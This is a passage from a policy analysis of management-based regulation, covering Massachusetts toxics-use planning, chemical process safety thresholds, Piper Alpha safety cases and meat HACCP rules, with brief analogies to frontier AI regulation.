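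Under the act, plants that use large amounts of listed chemicals must report their use and pay a fee every year, and complete a planning exercise every two years, according to TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*, a guide from the state institute that trains and advises them. The plan must assess how the plant uses each chemical and evaluate ways to use less, and a state-certified planner must sign off on it. The plant does not have to carry out any of the options it identifies, and the act does not limit its emissions. The act is a nearly pure example of a management-based duty that covers only planning.

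A toxics planning law relies on firms finding changes they want to make. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, explain that a firm forced to look for savings will usually adopt the changes that benefit both the environment and its profits. A manufacturer that finds it is paying both to buy solvent and to dispose of it has an obvious reason to use less.

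### Did the planning laws reduce pollution?

Thirteen other states had adopted similar laws by the end of the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used differences between states to estimate the laws' effects, with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. Congress created the register in 1986 after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people.

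Bennear compared changes in releases at plants subject to a planning law with changes at other plants, because reported releases were falling across the country and a before-and-after comparison would have credited the laws with a decline that was happening anyway. If covered plants cut their releases by 100,000 pounds and similar plants elsewhere cut theirs by 40,000, for example, the law's estimated effect would be a cut of 60,000 pounds. She found that covered plants reduced their total releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to take steps that prevent pollution at its source, such as changing a process or an ingredient, which the laws required them to look for.

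Coglianese and Nash report, from an earlier presentation of this research, that covered plants reduced their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. If that figure is annual, the reduction is large. It would be about 30 percent of the roughly 197,000 pounds that the average plant released per year in a different sample, made up of plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003.

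The comparison depends on plants in the 14 states being otherwise similar to plants elsewhere. States that pass environmental laws early may also have stricter inspectors or attract cleaner firms. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) supports this concern. In states that adopted pollution prevention programmes before 1990, the average plant released 78 percent as much as the average plant in states that adopted them after 1990.

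Bui and Kapon studied a wider set of programmes, including free technical advice, training, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. They followed 6,486 plants for 16 years and compared each plant's releases before and after its state adopted a programme, adjusting for national trends. They repeated the analysis for chemicals that the Clean Air Act did not already regulate.

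| Plants | Fall in releases, all chemicals studied | Fall in releases, chemicals outside the Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 17.7% |
| In states that adopted a programme before 1990 | 28.0% | 23.2% |
| In states that adopted one after 1990 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Bui and Kapon think that plants in the late-adopting states had already learned from others in the same industry elsewhere. Releases fell as more of an industry's plants in other states gained access to advice or training. If Bui and Kapon are right, comparing covered and uncovered plants understates what the programmes achieved, because uncovered plants also benefited.

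These results, like Bennear's, suggest that a state could reduce reported releases without setting a limit. They don't show that a duty to plan caused the reduction, since technical advice alone may have produced much of it. Conventional regulation is another possible cause. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui 2005), a study of petroleum refineries, concluded that much of the fall in reported toxic releases was a by-product of rules on ordinary air pollutants. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet a limit on one pollutant may also capture others. This probably doesn't explain the later results, which cover all industries and show the largest estimated effect for chemicals outside the Clean Air Act.

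Evidence from inside the plants is less encouraging. Campbell and Levenstein interviewed the planners who certify Massachusetts plans and concluded in *Low Hanging Fruit* that planning had led to only limited change. A survey of covered companies, *Program assessment at the 20 year mark*, found more management attention to environmental practices, better worker health and safety, and some financial savings. However, the state's own institute published the survey, and companies have reason to speak well of their own compliance. The obstacles they reported most often were technical problems, cost, worries about product quality and customer demands.

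Coglianese and Nash reviewed research on several kinds of management programme and found effects ranging from clearly positive to none. Many of the researchers and officials they brought together believed that the largest environmental improvements require heavy investment or a different business strategy, which planning alone seldom produces. They concluded that such programmes are worth using but too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection. Nash (2012), in *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*, nevertheless proposed the act as a model for nanomaterials, which were entering the market before anyone had good information about their risks. She argued that a law can at least make companies produce information and pay attention to hazards while regulators are still uncertain. The same argument applies to frontier AI, although it does not show that such a law would reduce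 harm.

### Self-reported releases

All the statistical studies of toxic releases have the weakness that they rely on numbers the plants themselves report. Many plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a change in the method of estimation can look like a change in pollution. Bui wrote in 2005 that the figures were extremely difficult for the government to verify and that quality surveys covered only about 50 plants.

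*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011), an earlier version of the Brandeis research, found that filing fees tended to raise reported releases. A fee seems unlikely to make a plant pollute more, so the plants may have been reporting more carefully. In the later version, plants changed their reported releases in response to fees and penalties, but only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Plants' reporting seems to depend partly on whether anyone can check it, which makes it difficult to tell how much actual releases fell when reported releases did.

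### Staying below the reporting line

The reports also leave out plants and chemicals that fall below set thresholds. The federal register covers a chemical only if the plant has at least ten full-time workers and, in a year, manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The weight thresholds are input thresholds because they depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles rather than how much it releases.

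A single weight threshold would apply equally to a mild irritant and a nerve poison, so lawmakers have set lower thresholds for some substances. *Threshold Amounts for Toxic or Hazardous Substances* (2021), in the Massachusetts General Laws, sets the threshold for manufacturing or processing at 25,000 pounds for most chemicals but 1,000 pounds for those the state classes as higher hazards. The Mercatus Center notes that in January 2001 the EPA lowered the federal threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100.

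A plant just above a threshold for using a chemical can escape its duties by using slightly less of it. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts notes that such a plant also stops paying the state's fee. Its reported releases of that chemical then fall to zero, even if its actual releases have hardly changed. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) estimated how much of the state's apparent progress could have arisen this way.

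Between 1990 and 1999, Massachusetts plants stopped reporting a chemical in more than 3,700 cases. The state's form let them say why, and about a third did. Two thirds of those that answered were still using the chemical, but in amounts below the line. Bennear used these answers to predict the reasons of the plants that had not given any. For a worst case, she then assumed that every plant that had slipped below the line went on releasing as much as in its last report. The totals, in millions of pounds, are:

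| | 1991 | 1999 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases as reported | 43.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Worst case, with missing releases added | 45.3 | 31.3 | 14.0 |

In the worst case, 9.3 million pounds of the reported 23.3 million pound fall, or 40 percent, never happened. If the missing releases instead shrank by about 5 percent a year, as reported releases tended to, the share is about 30 percent. The thresholds also distort comparisons between plants. Bennear sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest and found that accounting for the missing releases could change a plant's group up to 45 percent of the time.

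Plants just above the threshold were the most likely to drop below it. Some may have done so deliberately, but at that level a small cut made for any reason is enough. The off-site storage of chemicals that the National Academies committee described is clearer evidence of deliberate avoidance. In Massachusetts, a plant that goes from 11,000 pounds to 9,000 has also made a small reduction of the kind the act was meant to encourage, but it would be wrong to count its pollution as having ended.

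This may have made the planning laws look more effective than they were. A plant that has to write a plan and pay a fee has more reason to get below the threshold than one that only has to report, so reported releases could fall faster in states with planning laws even if actual releases did not. Bui and Kapon's sample, which is limited to plants that reported every year, removes only part of the problem, because a plant can stop reporting one chemical and continue to report another. Bennear could estimate the size of the error in Massachusetts only because the state requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use, whereas the federal register covers only releases and waste.

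## Chemical process safety: quantity thresholds that switch on risk management

The Bhopal leak led Congress to create the Toxics Release Inventory, and it also led to two American rules on chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The EPA, which is responsible for people outside the plant, issued its Risk Management Program in 1996. Both rules require a plant that holds more than a set weight of a listed chemical in one process to work out how that process could go wrong and control the danger. These rules are the closest older parallel to an AI law that requires a safety framework from any developer that uses more than a set amount of training compute.

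Coglianese and Lazer note that OSHA's rule covers drug makers, oil companies and public wastewater plants as well as the chemical industry. The threshold quantities vary by chemical, and the European Union sets its own under the Seveso directive, named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The European figures, converted here to pounds, apply to a whole site, while the American ones apply to a single process.

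| Chemical | OSHA | EPA | Seveso, lower tier | Seveso, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 1,500 | 2,500 | 22,000 | 55,000 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 441,000 |
| Phosgene | 100 | 500 | 660 | 1,650 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 250 | 10,000 | None | 330 |

In the United States, OSHA's and the EPA's thresholds for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal, differ by a factor of 40. OSHA assembled its list of chemicals from several existing lists, including those of New Jersey and Delaware, while the EPA used its own criteria for toxicity and flammability. OSHA also covers flammable liquids and gases as a class, with a threshold of 10,000 pounds.

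### What a covered plant has to do

OSHA's rule has 14 elements, among them training, maintenance, written operating procedures and a review of any change to the process. The central one is the process hazard analysis. A team that includes someone who works on the process examines it piece by piece, using a recognised method that the plant chooses. One common method is to ask, for each pipe or vessel, what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. For a pipe carrying chlorine from a tank to a reactor, reverse flow might push water into the tank. The team records what could cause this (a drop in tank pressure, say), what would stop it (a one-way valve) and whether that is enough. If the team recommends a second valve, management must resolve the recommendation and record what it did. The plant must update the analysis every five years and audit its own compliance with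 the rule every three years.

The EPA's rule requires much the same work, but the plant must also send the agency a plan and estimate how far the worst possible release would spread. That estimate helps determine the plant's duties. According to the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a process falls under Program 1, which has the lightest duties, if its worst release would not reach any homes, schools or other public places and it has had no accident with off-site consequences in the past five years. Program 3, the most demanding, covers most other processes in the chemical industry and any others that OSHA regulates, and Program 2 covers the rest. A cold store with 12,000 pounds of ammonia in open country could therefore have lighter duties than an identical one beside a school. Heim and Koessler's scheme for AI has a similar structure, with compute as a first filter.

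Inspection has been the weak part of the American system. In the ten years before an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, OSHA carried out nine comprehensive process safety inspections in the industries it had targeted, none of them at a refinery. The refinery was well above the threshold, so the duty to manage risk applied to it, but that duty did not prevent the explosion.

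### Two tiers in Europe

Under the Seveso directive, the quantity of dangerous substances at a site determines whether it is covered and how strict its duties are. A lower-tier site must notify the authorities, write a policy for preventing major accidents and run a management system to carry it out. An upper-tier site must also prepare an emergency plan and submit a safety report showing that it has identified its major hazards and taken the necessary measures. The authorities examine the report and must forbid operation if the measures are seriously deficient. They inspect upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless they have set a different schedule based on risk.

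European law also makes it harder to escape by holding a little less than the threshold of several chemicals. A site that is below every individual line must add up the fractions for chemicals with the same type of hazard:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the amount on site and Q is the threshold. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 10) and 25 tonnes of ammonia (threshold 50) scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the lower tier applies. The American rules test each listed toxic chemical separately. The European rules also cover whole classes of substance, such as anything toxic enough when inhaled, so officials don't have to think of every chemical in advance.

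### What the lists missed

In 1995 an explosion at Napp Technologies, a chemical plant in New Jersey, killed five workers. It was one of several accidents that raised concern about reactive chemicals, which can decompose violently or react with something else. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but writes no rules, searched more than 40 databases and other sources for similar cases. The CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) found 167 serious incidents between January 1980 and June 2001. Of these, 48 killed people, 108 in all. The board then checked whether the chemicals involved were covered:

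| Share of the 167 incidents | OSHA's rule | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical covered | 30% | 20% |
| Chemical not covered | 50% | 60% |
| Could not be determined | 20% | 20% |

The board could not tell whether the plants held more than the threshold amounts, so the share of incidents in regulated processes may have been even lower. But the study covered only reactive accidents, which the lists were worst at capturing, so it cannot show what share of all chemical accidents the lists missed. It also does not show that unlisted chemicals are as dangerous as listed ones, because industry uses far more of the unlisted ones.

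The problem was the proxy OSHA used for reactive hazards. It took its reactive chemicals from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) list that rated each substance's instability from 0 to 4, choosing those rated 3 or 4. But the NFPA had devised the ratings for firefighters arriving at an emergency, and they describe a substance in storage. They don't cover the effects of heating it, putting it under pressure or mixing it with any chemical other than water. Mixing incompatible chemicals caused 36 percent of the incidents, and runaway reactions caused 35 percent.

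Lowering the cut-off would not have solved this. Only about 10 percent of the incidents involved chemicals rated 3 or 4, and even a list of everything rated 1 or above would have covered fewer than half. The other chemicals were rated 0 or had never been rated. At BP Amoco Polymers in Georgia in 2001, the hazard was plastic waste workers had discharged into a tank during a failed start-up. The outside of the mass hardened and blocked the vents, while the core stayed hot and gave off gas. Three people died when workers tried to open the tank.

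Hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list, but it still exploded at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania in 1999, killing five people, one of them outside the plant. The company knew about the hazard but had evaluated it poorly. Poor evaluation seems to have been common. The CSB found information on causes for only 37 incidents, but in more than 60 percent of those the company had done too little to identify or evaluate its hazards. More than 90 percent of all the incidents involved hazards already described in published literature. A hazard analysis was therefore the right sort of remedy, but many of these plants had no legal duty to do one, and the rules did not require the others to look specifically for reactive hazards.

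### West Fertilizer

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them firefighters and others who had come to help, and injured more than 260. According to the CSB (2026), the explosion also damaged more than 350 homes and three schools, and three of the dead were members of the public in or near an apartment block and a nursing home within 600 feet.

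Ammonium nitrate was on neither agency's list. The company had filed a risk management plan with the EPA, but only because it also stored anhydrous ammonia. The plan considered an ammonia leak. The EPA's rule applies only to listed substances above their thresholds, so nobody had a duty under it to analyse the ammonium nitrate that exploded.

Adding ammonium nitrate to the list would have helped only if the threshold had been low enough. The Seveso directive lists it, and the EU tightened those limits after an ammonium nitrate explosion in Toulouse killed 31 people in 2001, but the lower tier for ordinary fertiliser grades now begins at 1,250 tonnes. West Fertilizer had an estimated 40 to 60 tons, and its ammonia was also below the European threshold, so the directive would probably not have covered the plant. The damage also depended heavily on how close the homes were, which quantity thresholds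 don't measure.

### Why the lists were slow to change

After the Napp explosion, six labour unions asked OSHA for an emergency revision to cover more reactive chemicals. The chemical and petroleum industries' trade associations replied in 1996 that the revision would cost a great deal, particularly for small businesses, and achieve little. In 1997 OSHA and EPA investigators jointly recommended that both agencies consider adding reactive chemicals. OSHA put the subject on its agenda in May 2001 and took it off that December.

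By 2002 OSHA had not changed its list in ten years, even to reflect the NFPA's revisions of the ratings in 1991 and 1994. The NFPA had stopped updating the ratings document and told the CSB that its ratings were not a sufficient basis for a regulatory list.

The agencies also faced a technical problem. The EPA said it could find no single property that identified a reactive chemical, because the danger depends so much on the process. Congress had told it to regulate by a list of substances, which suits toxic gases better than dangerous combinations of chemicals. The CSB recommended covering combinations and process conditions, using objective criteria such as the heat a reaction gives off, and told the EPA to ask Congress for more authority if necessary.

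Progress after that was slow. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reported the following year that the CSB was investigating six more reactive incidents, none of them in a regulated process. ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board irate at OSHA* describes the board's disappointment that OSHA would not say when it might decide. In 2020 an explosion at the Optima Belle plant in West Virginia killed a worker, and the consultancy Primatech notes that neither rule covered the process, partly because of the fixed lists. As of May 2026, the CSB still listed its recommendations to the EPA on reactive chemicals and fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate as open. The EPA had said it intended to consider both when it reviewed its list.

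Additions to the list are delayed partly because each one imposes an immediate expense on identifiable companies, while the people it might save are unknown. An outdated list also stays in force if the agency does nothing. AI compute thresholds could go out of date much faster, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps changing.

Exemptions leave gaps too. OSHA's rule exempts flammable liquids stored in tanks at atmospheric pressure and retailers, a category that long included many farm suppliers. A legal ruling, the Meer decision, widened the tank exemption to include tanks connected to a covered process. The CSB had repeatedly found accidents at such tanks, and in comments to OSHA after the West explosion it asked the agency to narrow the exemption.

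### Accident rates without a comparison group

The EPA requires covered plants to report serious accidents, so it should be possible to see whether they became safer. Researchers from the Wharton School and the EPA analysed the first plans, which about 15,000 plants filed around 1999. These plants reported roughly 1,900 accidents over the previous five years, or 380 a year. The EPA later counted about 150 a year for 2004 to 2013 and about 100 a year for 2016 to 2020, when about 12,000 plants were covered. On these figures, accidents per plant fell by about two thirds.

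The fall does not show how much the rule achieved. The requirements took effect across the country at about the same time, so there was no group of similar plants without them. OSHA's rule had already been in force for several years when the records began, so they don't cover a period before either rule. Meanwhile equipment improved, some dangerous plants closed, insurers became stricter, and the industry's main trade association ran its own safety programme. Plants may also have changed how carefully they reported. Bennear could compare toxic releases in states with and without planning laws, but comparing accidents at plants just above and just below an accident-rule threshold is harder, because the plants below don't have to file accident histories.

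Accidents are common enough for such a study. With 100 accidents a year and nothing else changing, three or four years of data before and after a new requirement would usually be enough to detect a 20 percent fall. This would work only for ordinary accidents, because disasters like Bhopal are too rare.

Counting deaths can also obscure how close an accident came to being a disaster. In 2019 a pipe ruptured at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, causing explosions that threw a 38,000-pound piece of equipment across the Schuylkill River. More than 5,000 pounds of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid escaped. The explosions had cut the power to the water sprays meant to contain the acid, and the backup power also failed. About 40 minutes passed before an employee in firefighting gear reached a valve and turned the water on by hand. Nobody died, so the accident ranks below many minor ones by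 death toll.

The most recent trend may be upward. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people recently rose by nearly 50 percent. The increase raises the same difficulty as the earlier fall.

### The American rules in 2026

The EPA's list has stayed much the same, but the duties it triggers have changed repeatedly. After the explosion in West, Texas, President Obama ordered a review, and in January 2017 the EPA added requirements that included outside audits and, for some industries, a study of safer technologies. The first Trump administration rescinded most of the new prevention requirements in 2019. In March 2024 the Biden administration restored and extended them. Under the 2024 rule, some refineries and chemical plants would have to adopt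 safer technology as well as study it, and certain employees would gain the authority to stop dangerous work.

On 24 February 2026 the EPA proposed to remove much of this again. It argues that the requirements duplicate OSHA's and that no specific data show that they have reduced accidents or would do so. It estimates that companies would save about $235 million to $242 million a year, more than two thirds of it from no longer having to adopt safer technology.

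The CSB objects that OSHA protects only workers, and that repealing requirements before companies have fully carried them out makes it impossible to measure their effect. Almost every management duty would also fail the EPA's test, since hardly any has evidence of that kind. A fairer test would be how effective the requirements need to be to justify their cost. If they cost $240 million a year and prevented 10 of the roughly 100 annual accidents, each accident prevented would cost $24 million. That would be expensive for preventing a typical accident but cheap for preventing another West. Whether the requirements justify their cost therefore depends on how many of the worst accidents they prevent, which can't be determined from the records.

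Honeywell's chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, illustrates the dispute over audits. Honeywell audited the plant itself in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. A release of hydrogen fluoride killed an employee there in October 2021. In January 2023 an explosion released more than 800 pounds of hydrogen fluoride and 1,600 pounds of chlorine, and in June 2024 another release seriously injured a contractor. Under the 2024 requirements, the 2021 death would have required Honeywell to use an outside auditor in 2023. The EPA has proposed either to abolish outside audits or to require them only after two reportable accidents in five years and end the requirement after ten years. The CSB calculates that under the second option Honeywell would not have needed an outside audit until 2026, two years after the third accident. The board says only that an earlier audit might have prevented that accident, and one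 case cannot support a stronger claim.

The comment period closed on 11 May. In August, the EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page still described the changes as a proposal. That month, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final version later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). OSHA asked for comments on widening its own rule in 2013 and again in 2022, but neither consultation had led to a proposed rule by 2025.

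### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Some critics of the American system want to require operators to argue that a plant is safe enough, as operators in the British North Sea must. In a fact sheet, the CSB (2018) called for rules that would make plants continuously reduce their major hazards. OSHA's standard requires a hazard analysis but sets no overall level of risk, and a plant can start operating without the agency's approval.

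Britain adopted its system after the deadliest offshore oil accident in history, the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 men. Workers on the platform had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another one failed. Gas liquids leaked and exploded, while neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the connected pipelines. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the platform's permit system for maintenance had broken down and that government inspections had been superficial. In 1990 he recommended that every operator submit a safety case.

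A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an installation is safe enough to operate. The operator describes the installation, identifies how a major accident could happen, estimates the likelihood and severity of each possible accident, and shows that it has reduced the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. The regulator must accept the case before operations begin, and the operator must then follow it and review it at least every five years. The law doesn't need a quantity threshold, because there are only a few hundred installations and every one needs an accepted case. A law could also require a safety case from every frontier AI developer if it had a way to identify them without a quantity threshold.

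"Reasonably practicable" means the operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 100 people work on a platform that has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill them all. British guidance treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, so this risk is in between. A blast wall that halves the risk would save an average of 0.01 lives a year, or 0.2 lives over 20 years. If the operator values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. If costs count as grossly disproportionate only above ten times the benefit, the operator has to build the wall unless it costs more than £4 million.

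Such a calculation brings a management duty closer to an outcome standard, because the operator has to defend an estimated level of risk. Offshore engineers can base that estimate on decades of records of how often valves and pipe joints leak. AI developers have no comparable record of how often a model helps someone carry out an attack or escapes its operators' control, so a similar figure in an AI safety case would rest largely on judgement.

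Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, and reported oil and gas leaks roughly halved between the early 2000s and the late 2010s. The absence of disasters is weak evidence that safety cases work, because disasters would be rare even without them. The fall in leaks is stronger evidence, but as with the American accident figures, other changes could explain some of it. Platforms closed, technology improved and the regulator ran separate campaigns against leaks. There have also been near misses, such as in 2012, when a well on the Elgin platform leaked gas for about seven weeks. The crew escaped, and the gas did not ignite.

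An accepted safety case can also stop matching the condition of the equipment. Between 2004 and 2007, British inspectors visited about 100 installations, all with accepted safety cases, and found that maintenance had been seriously neglected on many of them. The Royal Air Force also uses safety cases. In 2006, one of its Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They had left many hazards unresolved and missed the one that probably caused the fire.

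Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format encourages this, since people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. A regulator could do some of this itself by assigning its own experts to look for flaws in the argument, but they would need to understand the system nearly as well as the people who built it.

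## Food safety: hazard plans combined with Salmonella limits

Meat regulators can test a sample of the product for what makes people ill, whereas chemical and offshore regulators have no equivalent test. In the mid-1990s the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that bacteria on meat and poultry caused as many as 5 million illnesses and 4,000 deaths a year. Its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) had inspectors in every slaughterhouse, but they relied on sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect Salmonella.

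FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) required every meat and poultry plant to write and follow a plan for controlling its own hazards. It also required plants that slaughtered animals or ground raw meat to keep Salmonella below a numerical limit. The plan is a management-based duty, and the limit is an outcome standard. The limit uses contamination as a proxy for illness, since Salmonella on raw meat usually makes people ill only if somebody undercooks or mishandles the meat. Plants with at least 500 employees had to comply from January 1998, and the smallest from January 2000.

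### One plant's hazard plan

The planning method is called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. At a factory that makes cooked beef burgers, for example, staff would draw a flow chart from the delivery of the beef to the loading of the lorries and list what could make the food dangerous at each stage. The raw beef may carry bacteria, the grinder may shed bits of metal, and a cleaner may leave chemicals on a worktop.

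The staff then choose the critical control points, the steps where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The oven is the control point for bacteria, and a detector at the end of the line is the one for metal. Each control point needs a critical limit. For the oven, this might be that the centre of every burger stays at 70°C or above for two minutes, and the staff need evidence that this kills the bacteria. They also decide how to monitor the limit, for example by putting a probe into a burger every 15 minutes.

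Suppose the reading at 10:15 is only 64°C. The staff hold back everything cooked since the 10:00 reading, then cook it again or destroy it. They find and repair the faulty burner and record the reading, the cause and the repair. They must also check that the thermometers are accurate, and they must reassess the whole plan every year. Inspectors can read the plan and the records, but as Coglianese and Lazer note, a plant does not need the government's approval to start using its plan.

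A plant that sells raw ground beef does not cook the meat, so it has no step that reliably kills bacteria already in it. Its staff can keep the meat cold, clean the grinder and choose suppliers carefully.

### Why FSIS did not rely on testing the product

Officials thought that testing the finished food and destroying any batch that failed would be inadequate as the main strategy. Coglianese and Lazer explain that a laboratory can test only a few samples, and that fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Contamination is also patchy, even within a batch. If one package in 1,000 is contaminated, a laboratory that tests 60 packages will miss the problem 94 percent of the time. It would have to test about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a contaminated one.

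FSIS therefore used Salmonella tests to judge plants rather than batches. A positive sample did not make the meat illegal to sell, but too many positives over several weeks suggested that the plant's controls were not working.

### The 1996 limits

To set the limits, FSIS surveyed each type of product across the country and took the share of samples that contained Salmonella. It acknowledged that there was no scientific basis for calling any level safe. Instead, it required every plant to do at least as well as the existing national average. The limits therefore varied enormously:

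| Product | Limit (share of samples positive) | Samples in a set | Positives allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and heifers | 1.0% | 82 | 1 |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 53 | 5 |
| Broiler chickens | 20.0% | 51 | 12 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9% | 53 | 29 |

A turkey plant could comply even if nearly half its meat contained Salmonella. FSIS intended to lower the limits as the industry improved. It had first proposed that plants do the testing, but in the final rule it assigned the testing to its own inspectors, who would normally take about one sample per production day.

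For ground beef, five positives out of 53 is 9.4 percent, which is above the 7.5 percent limit. FSIS allowed this margin because a plant that meets the limit will sometimes have an unlucky run of samples. If a plant's true contamination rate is p, its chance of passing is the chance of getting five or fewer positives:

P(pass) = Σ (from k = 0 to 5) C(53, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(53 − k)

Here C(53, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 53 samples. The formula assumes the samples are independent. A plant that failed three sets in a row would lose its inspectors, and without inspection it could not legally sell meat. The table gives the chance of passing one set and of failing three in a row.

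| True contamination rate | Passes one set | Fails three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.01% |
| 7.5% (the limit) | 80% | 0.9% |
| 8% | 75% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 56% | 8% |
| 15% | 17% | 56% |
| 20% | 3% | 91% |

A plant at 8 percent, just above the limit, passes almost as often as one exactly at the limit. A plant at 10 percent, a third over the limit, still passes more than half the time. The tests reliably catch only plants far above the limit, such as one at 20 percent.

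More samples would help, but FSIS would need about 800 from each plant for a test that passes 80 percent of plants at the limit and only 5 percent of plants with a Salmonella rate of 10 percent. At one sample per working day, that would take more than three years.

### Did the rules make food safer?

According to Coglianese and Lazer, USDA found that Salmonella levels fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, after plants adopted hazard plans. In *Statement by Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman on Supreme Beef Decision* (2000), Glickman called the Salmonella standard "a clear success" and said that virtually all plants had met it.

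The comparison has no control group. Slaughterhouses were also starting to use new steam and hot-water treatments on carcasses, and some might have done so without the rule. Plants knew when FSIS was testing them, because an inspector took a sample each production day until the set was complete. They could have taken extra care during those weeks, as some counties seem to have cut pollution on days when the air monitors were running. Since the hazard plan and the Salmonella limit took effect on the same date at each plant, the figures cannot show which had the larger effect.

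Fewer bacteria on meat should mean less illness, but USDA admitted when it adopted the rule that it could not predict the effect. The combined rate of illness from seven foodborne bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001, though that figure covers all foods. According to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, USDA estimated that the rule would cost industry $2.2 billion over 20 years and would pay for itself if it reduced illness by 14 to 17 percent. A study four years later concluded that the costs could plausibly exceed the benefits.

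Better evidence on illness comes from fruit juice, for which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its own HACCP rule in 2001. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used outbreak records from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in illnesses linked to juice with the change in a comparison group. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and found that its benefits compared favourably with its costs. Juice causes few outbreaks, so one or two large ones could strongly affect the estimate. The rule also included an outcome standard for processing, which required producers to reduce the most dangerous bacteria at least 100,000-fold. They could do this by pasteurising the juice. The study therefore supports combining planning with a required result, but does not isolate the effect of planning.

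### What auditors found in the plans

Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how well FSIS was enforcing the planning duty. GAO's *Meat and Poultry* (2002) reported that FSIS had reviewed hazard plans in depth at 47 plants and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of those 44 plants, the hazard analysis was incomplete. One plant had failed two sets of Salmonella tests without listing Salmonella as a likely hazard. Another had identified a biological hazard in the animals it received and listed government inspection as its control.

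FSIS chose these 47 plants because it suspected serious problems, and 31 of them had failed the Salmonella standard twice in a row. So the result does not show how many of the roughly 5,000 plants in the country had bad plans.

When FSIS reviewed randomly selected plants in three districts, it found that inspectors at about 91 percent of them had failed to record shortcomings in basic requirements, such as missing evidence for the hazard analysis. In the 2001 fiscal year, inspectors recorded no HACCP violations at 55 percent of the country's plants, which surprised FSIS officials when GAO showed them the figure. FSIS did not expect its ordinary inspectors to judge whether a plan was scientifically sound, because they lacked the expertise. It had 32 specialists who could do this and thought it might need 500. Plans that existed only on paper were hard to detect, even though this field had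 far more inspectors per company than most.

The Salmonella tests partly made up for this by helping FSIS decide which plants to review, although they could not identify what was wrong with a plan. Most of the 47 plants were reviewed because of their test results. At 10 of the plants where reviewers found serious problems in how staff carried out the plan, the regular inspectors had recorded no HACCP violations in the previous year.

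Acting on the results took much longer. Plants that failed two sets passed a third an average of 20 months after the first failure. FSIS also routinely put suspensions on hold so that plants could keep operating while they fixed their problems. Its guidance allowed 90 days for these holds, but they averaged 10 months in the three districts GAO examined.

The FDA introduced HACCP plans for seafood in 1997 but had no comparable measure of results. According to GAO's *Federal Oversight of Seafood Does Not Sufficiently Protect Consumers* (2001), 31 percent of firms had a complete plan in 1998 and 44 percent in 1999. In the three districts the auditors studied, more than half of inspections found serious violations. About 48 percent of the products inspectors chose to examine were not being processed that day, so inspectors could only read the paperwork for those products.

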